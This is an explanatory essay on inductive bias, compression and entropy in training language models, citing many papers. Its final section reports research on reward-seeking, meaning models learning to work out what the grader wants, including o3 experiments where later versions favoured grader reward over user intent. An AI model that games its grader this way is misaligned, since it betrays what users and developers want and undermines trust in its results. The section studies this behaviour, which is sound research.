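Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3, because some of the scored games aren't public. Astra summarised unfamiliar games in its own compact notation and used it to plan its moves. A preference for short descriptions might well explain this, but so might training on a lot of mathematics and computer code.

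## Language models: how much of their reasoning comes from inductive bias

A language model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle may have a bias towards short rules, or its training data may have contained thousands of similar puzzles. We can't tell which from compression alone, because a language model already compresses its data during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

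### Pretraining as a prequential code

In the prequential code, a network encodes each new piece of data after training on the earlier pieces. Pretraining involves the same calculation. If the network sees each token only once, its loss on a batch shows how well it predicts text that hasn't yet affected its weights. The sum of these losses, in bits, is

−Σ log₂ pₜ(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where pₜ is the network's prediction when token xₜ arrives. This sum is the prequential code length of the text. Suppose a network trains on a trillion tokens and its loss falls as follows:

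| Tokens | Average bits per token | Total, in billions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| First billion | 8 | 8 |
| Next 99 billion | 3.5 | 346.5 |
| Last 900 billion | 2.8 | 2,520 |

The total is about 2,875 billion bits, or 360 gigabytes, plus perhaps a megabyte for the training program. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a plain list of the tokens takes 16 bits per token, or 2,000 gigabytes in all. The sender doesn't need to transmit the network's weights, which would take another 200 gigabytes if there were 100 billion of them at 16 bits each.

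This code works in practice. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), variants of two neural compressors hold the top two places on a standard test of text compression. One of them, NNCP, trains its network on the text while compressing it. Sending a finished network is much less efficient. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) points out that large pretrained models compress worse than standard algorithms once we count their weights.

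Any network trained in a single pass gives a prequential code, even if it learns badly. Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the current batch, but it doesn't change the architecture or the training procedure to reduce the total code length. Developers do that when they choose the settings that make the loss fall fastest.

### A preference for simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues measured the bias of language models more directly, using number sequences. They built formulas from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with complexity, much as they would under the Solomonoff prior. Larger versions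 of GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 might have learned this preference, since square numbers probably appear online far more often than sequences with complicated formulas. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. They had the networks generate sequences of ten symbols and measured the complexity of each sequence by the length of its repeating block. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, so part of the preference comes from the architecture and the random weights. Training on text made the preference even stronger.

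The test of untrained networks detects only repetition, a very limited kind of simplicity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a compressor can favour statistically simple strings without coming close to Kolmogorov complexity, and that low prediction loss doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length. This objection is weaker for the GPT-3 experiment, because a sequence such as 0, 3, 8, 15 doesn't repeat. But the formulas in that experiment have no loops, so it still leaves out many of the procedures that matter for reasoning.

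Untrained networks also show that a simplicity bias isn't enough for reasoning, since they have the bias but can solve only very simple patterns.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

A trained language model can often infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that this involves a second prequential code. The model predicts each example from the earlier ones, so its total loss on the prompt is the prequential code length of the examples. Here the learner is the network itself, and pretraining adjusts its weights to shorten this code. The ordinary loss therefore includes the description length of the examples in the prompt, but not that of the network.

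For example, suppose every prompt contains 20 yes-or-no labels that follow one of 16 equally common rules. A network that has learned the rules needs at most 4 bits for all 20 labels, because 4 bits are enough to identify one rule out of 16. A network that only memorises the labels in the prompt needs about 20 bits.

To test the theory, Elmoznino and colleagues trained some networks in the usual way and others to predict examples that had already appeared in the prompt. The second objective rewards fitting known examples but not generalising. With few examples, the networks trained in the usual way predicted new ones better. When the researchers gave both kinds of network 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, those trained to fit known examples used unnecessary high powers of x. With many examples, both kinds did equally well, as MDL would suggest.

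In-context learning did worse on a version of Mastermind, in which a player infers a secret code of eight digits from partly correct guesses. Given enough examples, a small network trained from scratch by gradient descent beat the in-context learner. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a Transformer provides too little computation, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary. GPT-4 did worse than a method that only counted how often each answer had appeared, even though the prompt described the task. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers scored its immediate prediction instead of letting it write out its reasoning, so the result is little evidence about current models.

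Calling the learned preference Occam's razor is also problematic, because to an ideal in-context learner, simple rules are those that were common in its training data. If one rule applies in half of the training prompts, the learner needs at most 1 bit to identify it, however long the rule's program is. The theory thus explains why a language model would prefer familiar rules to arbitrary ones, but it explains a preference for short programs only if short programs produced most of the model's data.

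### Compression and test scores

If compression leads to reasoning, models that compress text better should also do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' test scores with the average number of bits they needed per character of text. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and the relationship was nearly linear for knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.951 on TriviaQA (factual knowledge), −0.890 on MMLU and −0.881 on HellaSwag (common sense).

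These correlations are strong, but they don't show that compression causes reasoning, because larger models trained on more text usually improve at both. The strongest of the three correlations is for the test that depends most on memorised facts, which makes sense because knowing a fact helps a model predict text that mentions it.

A year later, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested the relationship on code models across several programming languages and kinds of task. Better compression still went with higher scores, but the relationship was logarithmic, and the linear relationship found earlier may have been one end of this curve. There is less reason to expect either pattern in models also trained with reinforcement learning, because that training rewards correct answers and can change how well a model predicts ordinary text.

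### Training on the output of random programs

If the training data determine which rules are simple for an in-context learner, we could give it a bias towards short programs by choosing those data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. They prove that this would produce a predictor based on the Solomonoff prior if the data were unlimited and the network could learn anything.

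The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions, ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the output better, and output from longer programs was harder to predict. Training Transformers on this data made them slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing a string. But Transformers trained directly on those tasks still failed on sequences four times as long as the ones in training.

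In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which adds patterns that another network can learn. A Transformer trained on the results predicted six simple datasets better than chance without having been trained on them, and larger Transformers did better. Training it further on real data, including text and code, was faster and gave better results than training from scratch.

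Most short random programs do nothing interesting, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the programs. This network earned a reward when learning from a program's output would push the first network further in the direction of its recent progress. Output that was already easy to predict, or was pure noise, earned no reward. The table shows when certain kinds of sequence first appeared, and when we would expect them from random programs.

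| Sequence | Example | First round with learned programs | Expected round with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | about 105 |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 256 | after 53,000 |
| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 512 | after 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | 512 | after 53,000 |

As training continued, the network trained on learned programs steadily improved at predicting text, images and music, while the one trained on random programs improved much more slowly. Neither network trained on natural data, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Networks trained on learned programs could also infer tasks from a prompt, with almost 100% accuracy on reversing strings, while those trained on random programs could not learn most of these tasks. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights. Since both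 methods drew on the same set of possible programs, the comparison suggests that a prior based only on program length is a poor guide to what is worth learning.

### What an approximation can miss

No network can fully match Solomonoff's method. *Solomonoff induction* traces one reason to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write an only slightly longer program that runs the predictor at each step and prints the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor is then wrong about every bit the program prints.

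A predictor with nearly optimal expected loss can still fail badly on rare tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total expected loss is within η bits of the best possible. Its extra error on a task with prior weight w can be as large as about η/w. For example, if η is 0.001 and a certain opening occurs in one sequence in a billion, the predictor could guess at random for a million bits after that opening and raise its expected loss by at most 0.001 bits. The weighted average of the extra error over all tasks, however, is no more than about η.

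The theorem describes the worst case, so real networks may not fail in this way. But it shows that an excellent average loss does not rule out very poor performance on unusual problems, which are the ones reasoning is supposed to help with. Li and Teng propose training more on important rare tasks. If a task becomes a thousand times as common in training, the limit on its extra error falls by the same factor.

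### Do the gains last in real language models?

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) suggests that models could learn to reason from abstract data, separately from acquiring knowledge. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models with up to 3 billion weights. Before training on text, the models learned to predict grids of cells that changed according to a random rule, which differed for each sequence. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size, so the data were far from the simplest available.

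Training on 164 million tokens of this data lowered the models' later perplexity on text (the exponential of the average loss) by up to 6%. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. When models had 32 attempts at each GSM8K maths problem, the share they solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning and language tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

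*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) then found that the gain in text prediction depended on how the comparison models were initialized. Repeating one of the experiments gave a 5.4% improvement. But initializing the token vectors at one-fiftieth the size improved the ordinary model by 9%, and the benefit of the cellular automata disappeared. Smaller token vectors and cellular automata may partly make up for the same poor initialization.

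Stern and colleagues also varied the amount of text. When synthetic training was added to the usual training, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best initial weights the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When it replaced some of the training on text, it never improved text prediction, even compared with repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also began to lose what they had learned from the synthetic data as soon as they switched to text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve text prediction.

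These results suggest that an artificial prior is useful mainly when text is scarce. They provide less evidence about reasoning, because most of the tests measured text prediction and all the models had fewer than a billion weights.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict its training data well without having learned the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this with an inductive bias probe. The researchers repeatedly train copies of a model further on small artificial datasets consistent with some theory of the world, then check whether the functions the copies learn follow that theory on new inputs. If the model has learned the theory, it should need only a few examples to apply it to a related question.

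They used the probe on a Transformer trained to predict the paths of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces acting on planets, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. It seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked only for particular tasks.

This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law, but weaker evidence against a simplicity bias. A single planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, and Kepler's laws describe its position over time without reference to force. If the data contain little else, stating Newton's law hardly shortens the description. Its advantage under MDL comes from covering many phenomena, such as falling objects, tides and the pull of one planet on another. A learner that followed MDL faithfully might therefore also prefer the narrower rule until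 its data included some of these other phenomena.

The training task also matters. Training a model only to predict positions does not require it to store forces in a form it can easily reuse. Large language models train on physics textbooks as well as numbers, so the failure of a model trained only on orbits may not apply to them.

### Soft biases and the leading models

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that deep learning generalises because of soft inductive biases. A soft bias allows a very wide range of functions but prefers the simpler ones that fit the data, whereas a hard bias rules out some functions completely, such as by allowing only straight lines. As an example of a soft bias, Goldblum and colleagues fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the square of each term's power. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial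 on small datasets and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one on large datasets.

Soft biases can be explicit or implicit. CompressARC has an explicit one, because its loss includes the length of a description. In most language models, the bias is implicit and comes from the architecture, the initial weights and gradient descent. No leading laboratory is publicly known to train its models with an explicit penalty on description length. Weight decay is common, but it is a rough substitute for such a penalty.

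These models can nevertheless reason very well. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. The day after the release, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Bengio and Hu's doubt in 2023 that scaling would make language models reason reliably therefore now looks too pessimistic, and this kind of reasoning did not require the separate,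 compact world model they proposed to train.

Claude found a correct proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis without first finding the shortest one. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, and a version posted five days later had 76,000. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the shorter version as well. The length of a proof is not the description length of the network that found it, so these figures are only weak evidence about Claude's inductive bias.

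An explicit penalty might matter little at this scale because small savings per token add up. Over a trillion tokens, a procedure that saves one bit per million tokens saves a million bits, so a learner that followed MDL would adopt it even if it took 500,000 bits to state. With only 1,000 labels, as in many of the small experiments, the number of bits needed to state a rule can easily decide which rule the learner adopts. Pakman and colleagues' finding that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce fits this pattern.

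Implicit biases still matter, because even a trillion tokens leave many questions open, and a model's answers to these questions must depend on some bias. Teney and colleagues' network with no preference for low frequencies was practically useless even after training, so the leading models probably rely on a simplicity bias. But nobody has trained a comparable model without that bias, so we can't measure how much of their reasoning it explains.

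Another possibility is that the leading models reason better because a hard bias no longer limits them. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a standard Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that take a long time to run. A model that writes out intermediate steps can spend more computation on harder problems. The leading models also learn through reinforcement learning which steps lead to correct answers, so we can't infer from their results how well they would reason after pretraining alone.

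## Entropy in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train the leading language models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that end in a correct answer. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which method the model should prefer, or whether it should keep more than one. An entropy bonus favours keeping every method that works.

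### Reward plus entropy

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

average reward + α × entropy

where α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The calculation is the same as for Jaynes's die, with reward in place of the number of spots. The best policy gives an answer y with reward r(y) a probability of

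π(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B, which earn a reward of 1, and one wrong method, which earns 0. If α is 0.5, each correct method has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the wrong one has a weight of 1, so the probabilities are about 47%, 47% and 6%. Without the entropy term, every split between A and B is equally good, and training may put all the probability on whichever method it reinforced first. The entropy term prevents this, but the policy keeps using the wrong method about 6% of the time. A smaller α makes such mistakes rarer.

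Developers often add a different term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the penalty is β × KL(π‖π_ref), the best policy becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

| Policy | Correct method A | Correct method B | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (one of many best policies) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
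| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |
| Example of a reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Penalty for leaving that model, β = 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% |

In the last row, A is still six times as likely as B, as it was under the reference model, because the two earn the same reward. The reference model acts as a prior, so any bias from pretraining carries over to the trained policy. With a uniform reference model, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

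### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a language model's whole answers is hard to calculate, so researchers usually average the entropy of the next-token probabilities over everything the model writes. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy this way. This average only roughly measures variety in reasoning, since a model can vary its wording while always using the same method.

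Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this average in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained the models on maths and coding problems without an entropy bonus or a reference penalty. Entropy fell almost to zero in every model, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for 94% and 93%.

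They also found that a model's test score R closely followed its entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the data, but three training algorithms gave the same curve. Under the formula, the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when the entropy H falls to 0. For example, if a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 30% at 0.3, the formula gives a maximum score of about 37%. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict their scores over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point.

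Whether reinforcement lowers entropy depends on how likely the rewarded answer already was. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the first answer is correct and training raises it to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the second is correct and training raises it to 20%, entropy rises to 0.72 bits. Cui and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified policy: the change in entropy at each step is approximately

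−η Cov(log π(y), π(y)A(y))

where η is the step size and the advantage A(y) is how much better an answer does than average. In their experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was largest on easy problems, where the model's favourite answer was usually right.

Score and entropy both change steadily during training, so the smooth curve between them doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Experiments that change entropy are better evidence, and the simplest ones failed. The entropy bonus barely affected entropy with α between 0.0001 and 0.001, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but scores were no better than without the bonus. A reference penalty also kept entropy stable, but it lowered the scores.

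Cui and colleagues had more success by restricting only a few tokens. The 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table compares both methods with GRPO, a standard algorithm that judges each attempt against the average reward for the same problem. The averages in the table cover seven maths tests. AIME is a competition for American high-school students.

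| Method | 7 billion weights, average | 32 billion weights, average | 32 billion weights, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 30.8 |

Clip-higher lets GRPO keep rewarding an increase in a token's probability until it reaches 1.28 times its old value, instead of the usual 1.2. Under the usual limit, a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which holds back rare ideas. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the upper limit lowers entropy and that the matching limit on decreases in probability raises it.

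KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's plateau, yet it scored better. This contradicts the curve, which predicts a lower score at higher entropy. The plain bonus also kept entropy up but didn't improve scores, so average entropy can't be all that matters.

### Where the uncertainty is

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) helps explain why the plain entropy bonus failed. It measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.67. The highest-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forks, were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. An entropy bonus applies to every token, so it also adds randomness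 to how the model finishes words.

They then trained three models, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy to update the weights. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

| Model | All tokens | Forks only | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 24% |

Training the smallest model on only the other four-fifths worked much worse. Leaving out tokens that are almost certain should make little difference, since raising a probability of 0.999 hardly changes the weights. The gains in the larger models are more surprising. Wang and colleagues attribute them to exploration, because entropy stayed higher when they trained on only the forks. The longer answers may also have helped, although the smallest model's answers grew by more than a third with almost no benefit.

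Too much entropy can be as harmful as too little. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that excess entropy lets noise overwhelm the training signal, and reports that clip-higher prevents entropy collapse but doesn't stop training from stalling later. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy: the clipping limits, the reuse of attempts from older versions of the model, and the variety of the training data.

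*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proposes keeping entropy up by adjusting the model before reinforcement learning begins, lowering the probabilities of tokens the model is overconfident about and raising those of unlikely ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, shows that entropy collapse is still a problem. In one logged run, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. The guide recommends measuring entropy from the first step and keeping it within a middle range.

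### Improving scores by lowering entropy

Several papers from 2025 did the opposite. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for being confident, without telling them whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose on five maths and science tests. Some of the biggest gains came from models that had scored close to zero because they didn't follow the instructions, so part of the improvement probably came from presenting answers properly. But models that already followed instructions improved too.

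*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reported larger gains from ten training steps on one unlabelled problem than from reinforcement learning with thousands of examples, according to the summary in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025). The same summary describes a method by Agarwal and colleagues that lowers entropy while the model is answering, without changing its weights. With this method, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights matched or beat GPT-4o, a leading model from 2024, on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

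*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) measures semantic entropy, which is entropy over meanings instead of tokens. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven out of ten answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Training lowers it, mostly by raising the probability of the most common answer.

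This helps when a model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose that on seven problems out of ten, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. Taking a majority vote over many answers from the original model would have the same effect.

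The gain then stops, because the model has lost the correct answers to the three harder problems. Training with verified rewards could still have taught the model these answers, because one attempt in five was correct. Reinforcing those attempts would at first have raised the entropy. So lowering entropy can improve the model quickly, but keeping some entropy lets training with correct answers continue to improve it.

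The two kinds of training also look alike at first. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that scores rise as entropy falls in ordinary RLVR as well. Cui and colleagues explain that a model's confidence is a good guide to correctness early in training, so reinforcing its confident answers is fairly safe. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the further entropy collapsed, the worse the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Lowering entropy therefore tends to make confidence a less reliable guide, and the method depends on that reliability.

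Where in a response the entropy falls may matter too. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that accuracy was most closely related to confidence in the last few tokens of a response. Wang and colleagues found that extra randomness did much less harm at the forks than at other tokens, and that a moderate amount at the forks could even help. A model could therefore explore different methods while becoming more certain of its final answer.

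### Was the ability already in the base model?

Training that only lowers entropy uses no information about which answers are correct. If it improves accuracy on new problems, the model must already have been able to solve them some of the time. Agarwal and colleagues' result is especially clear evidence of this because the weights never changed.

The evidence on RLVR is less conclusive. After Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights, 87% of its most uncertain positions were the same as in the base model, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This suggests that training mostly changed what the model chose at positions where it was already uncertain. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLVR raised Pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, but for large K lowered Pass@K, the share solved at least once in K attempts.

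For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but Pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. The trained model is more reliable but can solve fewer problems.

Reinforcement learning may still be able to add abilities. Cui and colleagues argue that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the formula with a reference penalty, a solution with zero probability in the base model stays at zero, but a very small probability can grow enormously. If the base model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts and β is 0.05, the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time. Calling that solution "already in the base model" is technically true but misleading. In practice, eight attempts at a problem would almost never produce it,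 so training needs a series of easier problems or some other way to make the solution more likely first.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, aim for variety from the start. They build a solution step by step and learn to produce each complete solution y with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(y) = R(y) / Z

Two correct methods with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0 would have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%. For text, which a model writes in only one order, a simple way to train such a network is to minimise

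[log Z + log P(y) − log R(y)]²

where the network learns Z as well. The loss is zero for every solution only when the probabilities match the rewards. If we set R(y) = exp(r(y)/α), this is the best policy of maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

The two methods differ for objects that can be built in more than one order, such as molecules. If there are six ways to assemble one molecule and only one to assemble another, an entropy bonus on the individual steps makes the first six times as likely even when their rewards are equal. GFlowNets correct for this, so the two molecules are equally likely.

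Bengio and Hu want this variety because several explanations usually fit the same limited data, and relying on only one can lead to confident mistakes. They list uses in drug discovery and in inferring which variables cause which. In 2023 Edward Hu, Bengio and colleagues applied GFlowNets to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as something to infer, and trained a model to sample each chain of steps in proportion to the base model's probability of writing that chain followed by the correct answer. The method worked well with few training examples on tasks that required several steps or tool use.

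The method also makes the probability of a reasoning chain depend directly on its description length. If one chain and its answer take 20 bits to encode under the base model and another takes 23, the trained model should generate the first eight times as often. Chains with shorter codes are more likely, but longer ones remain possible. In 2025, Xuekai Zhu and colleagues applied a similar objective to RLVR in FlowRL, which had higher average maths scores than GRPO.

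### Varied training and reward-seeking

Entropy keeps different strategies available, but the rewards determine which of them spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes models more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning that they work out what the grader wants and do it.

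The reason is the amount of practice each strategy gets. A model can learn a separate trick for each environment, or it can learn to think about the grader in all of them. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. With ten environments, the model can practice each trick in about 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can practice each trick in only about ten, while a strategy that carries over across environments can benefit from all 10,000. In the simulations, even a strategy that was very rare at first became dominant if the training was varied enough.

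This is similar to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that learned search becomes worthwhile once a model can reuse it in enough environments. One reader of *Physics of RL* suggested adding a penalty for each skill, so that a single general strategy would be penalised less than many separate tricks. The argument would then also be about description length. Another point from the discussion is that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A variety of environments therefore favours general strategies, but not necessarily the ones developers want.

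The toy model's result depends on strong assumptions. Thinking about the grader has to earn more reward on average at the start and carry over between environments at least as well as the separate tricks do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help when the network does think about it, an assumption its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

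Experiments on real language models have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3 from different stages of training that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions favored what the grader rewarded more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, 2026) tried to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computation for each.
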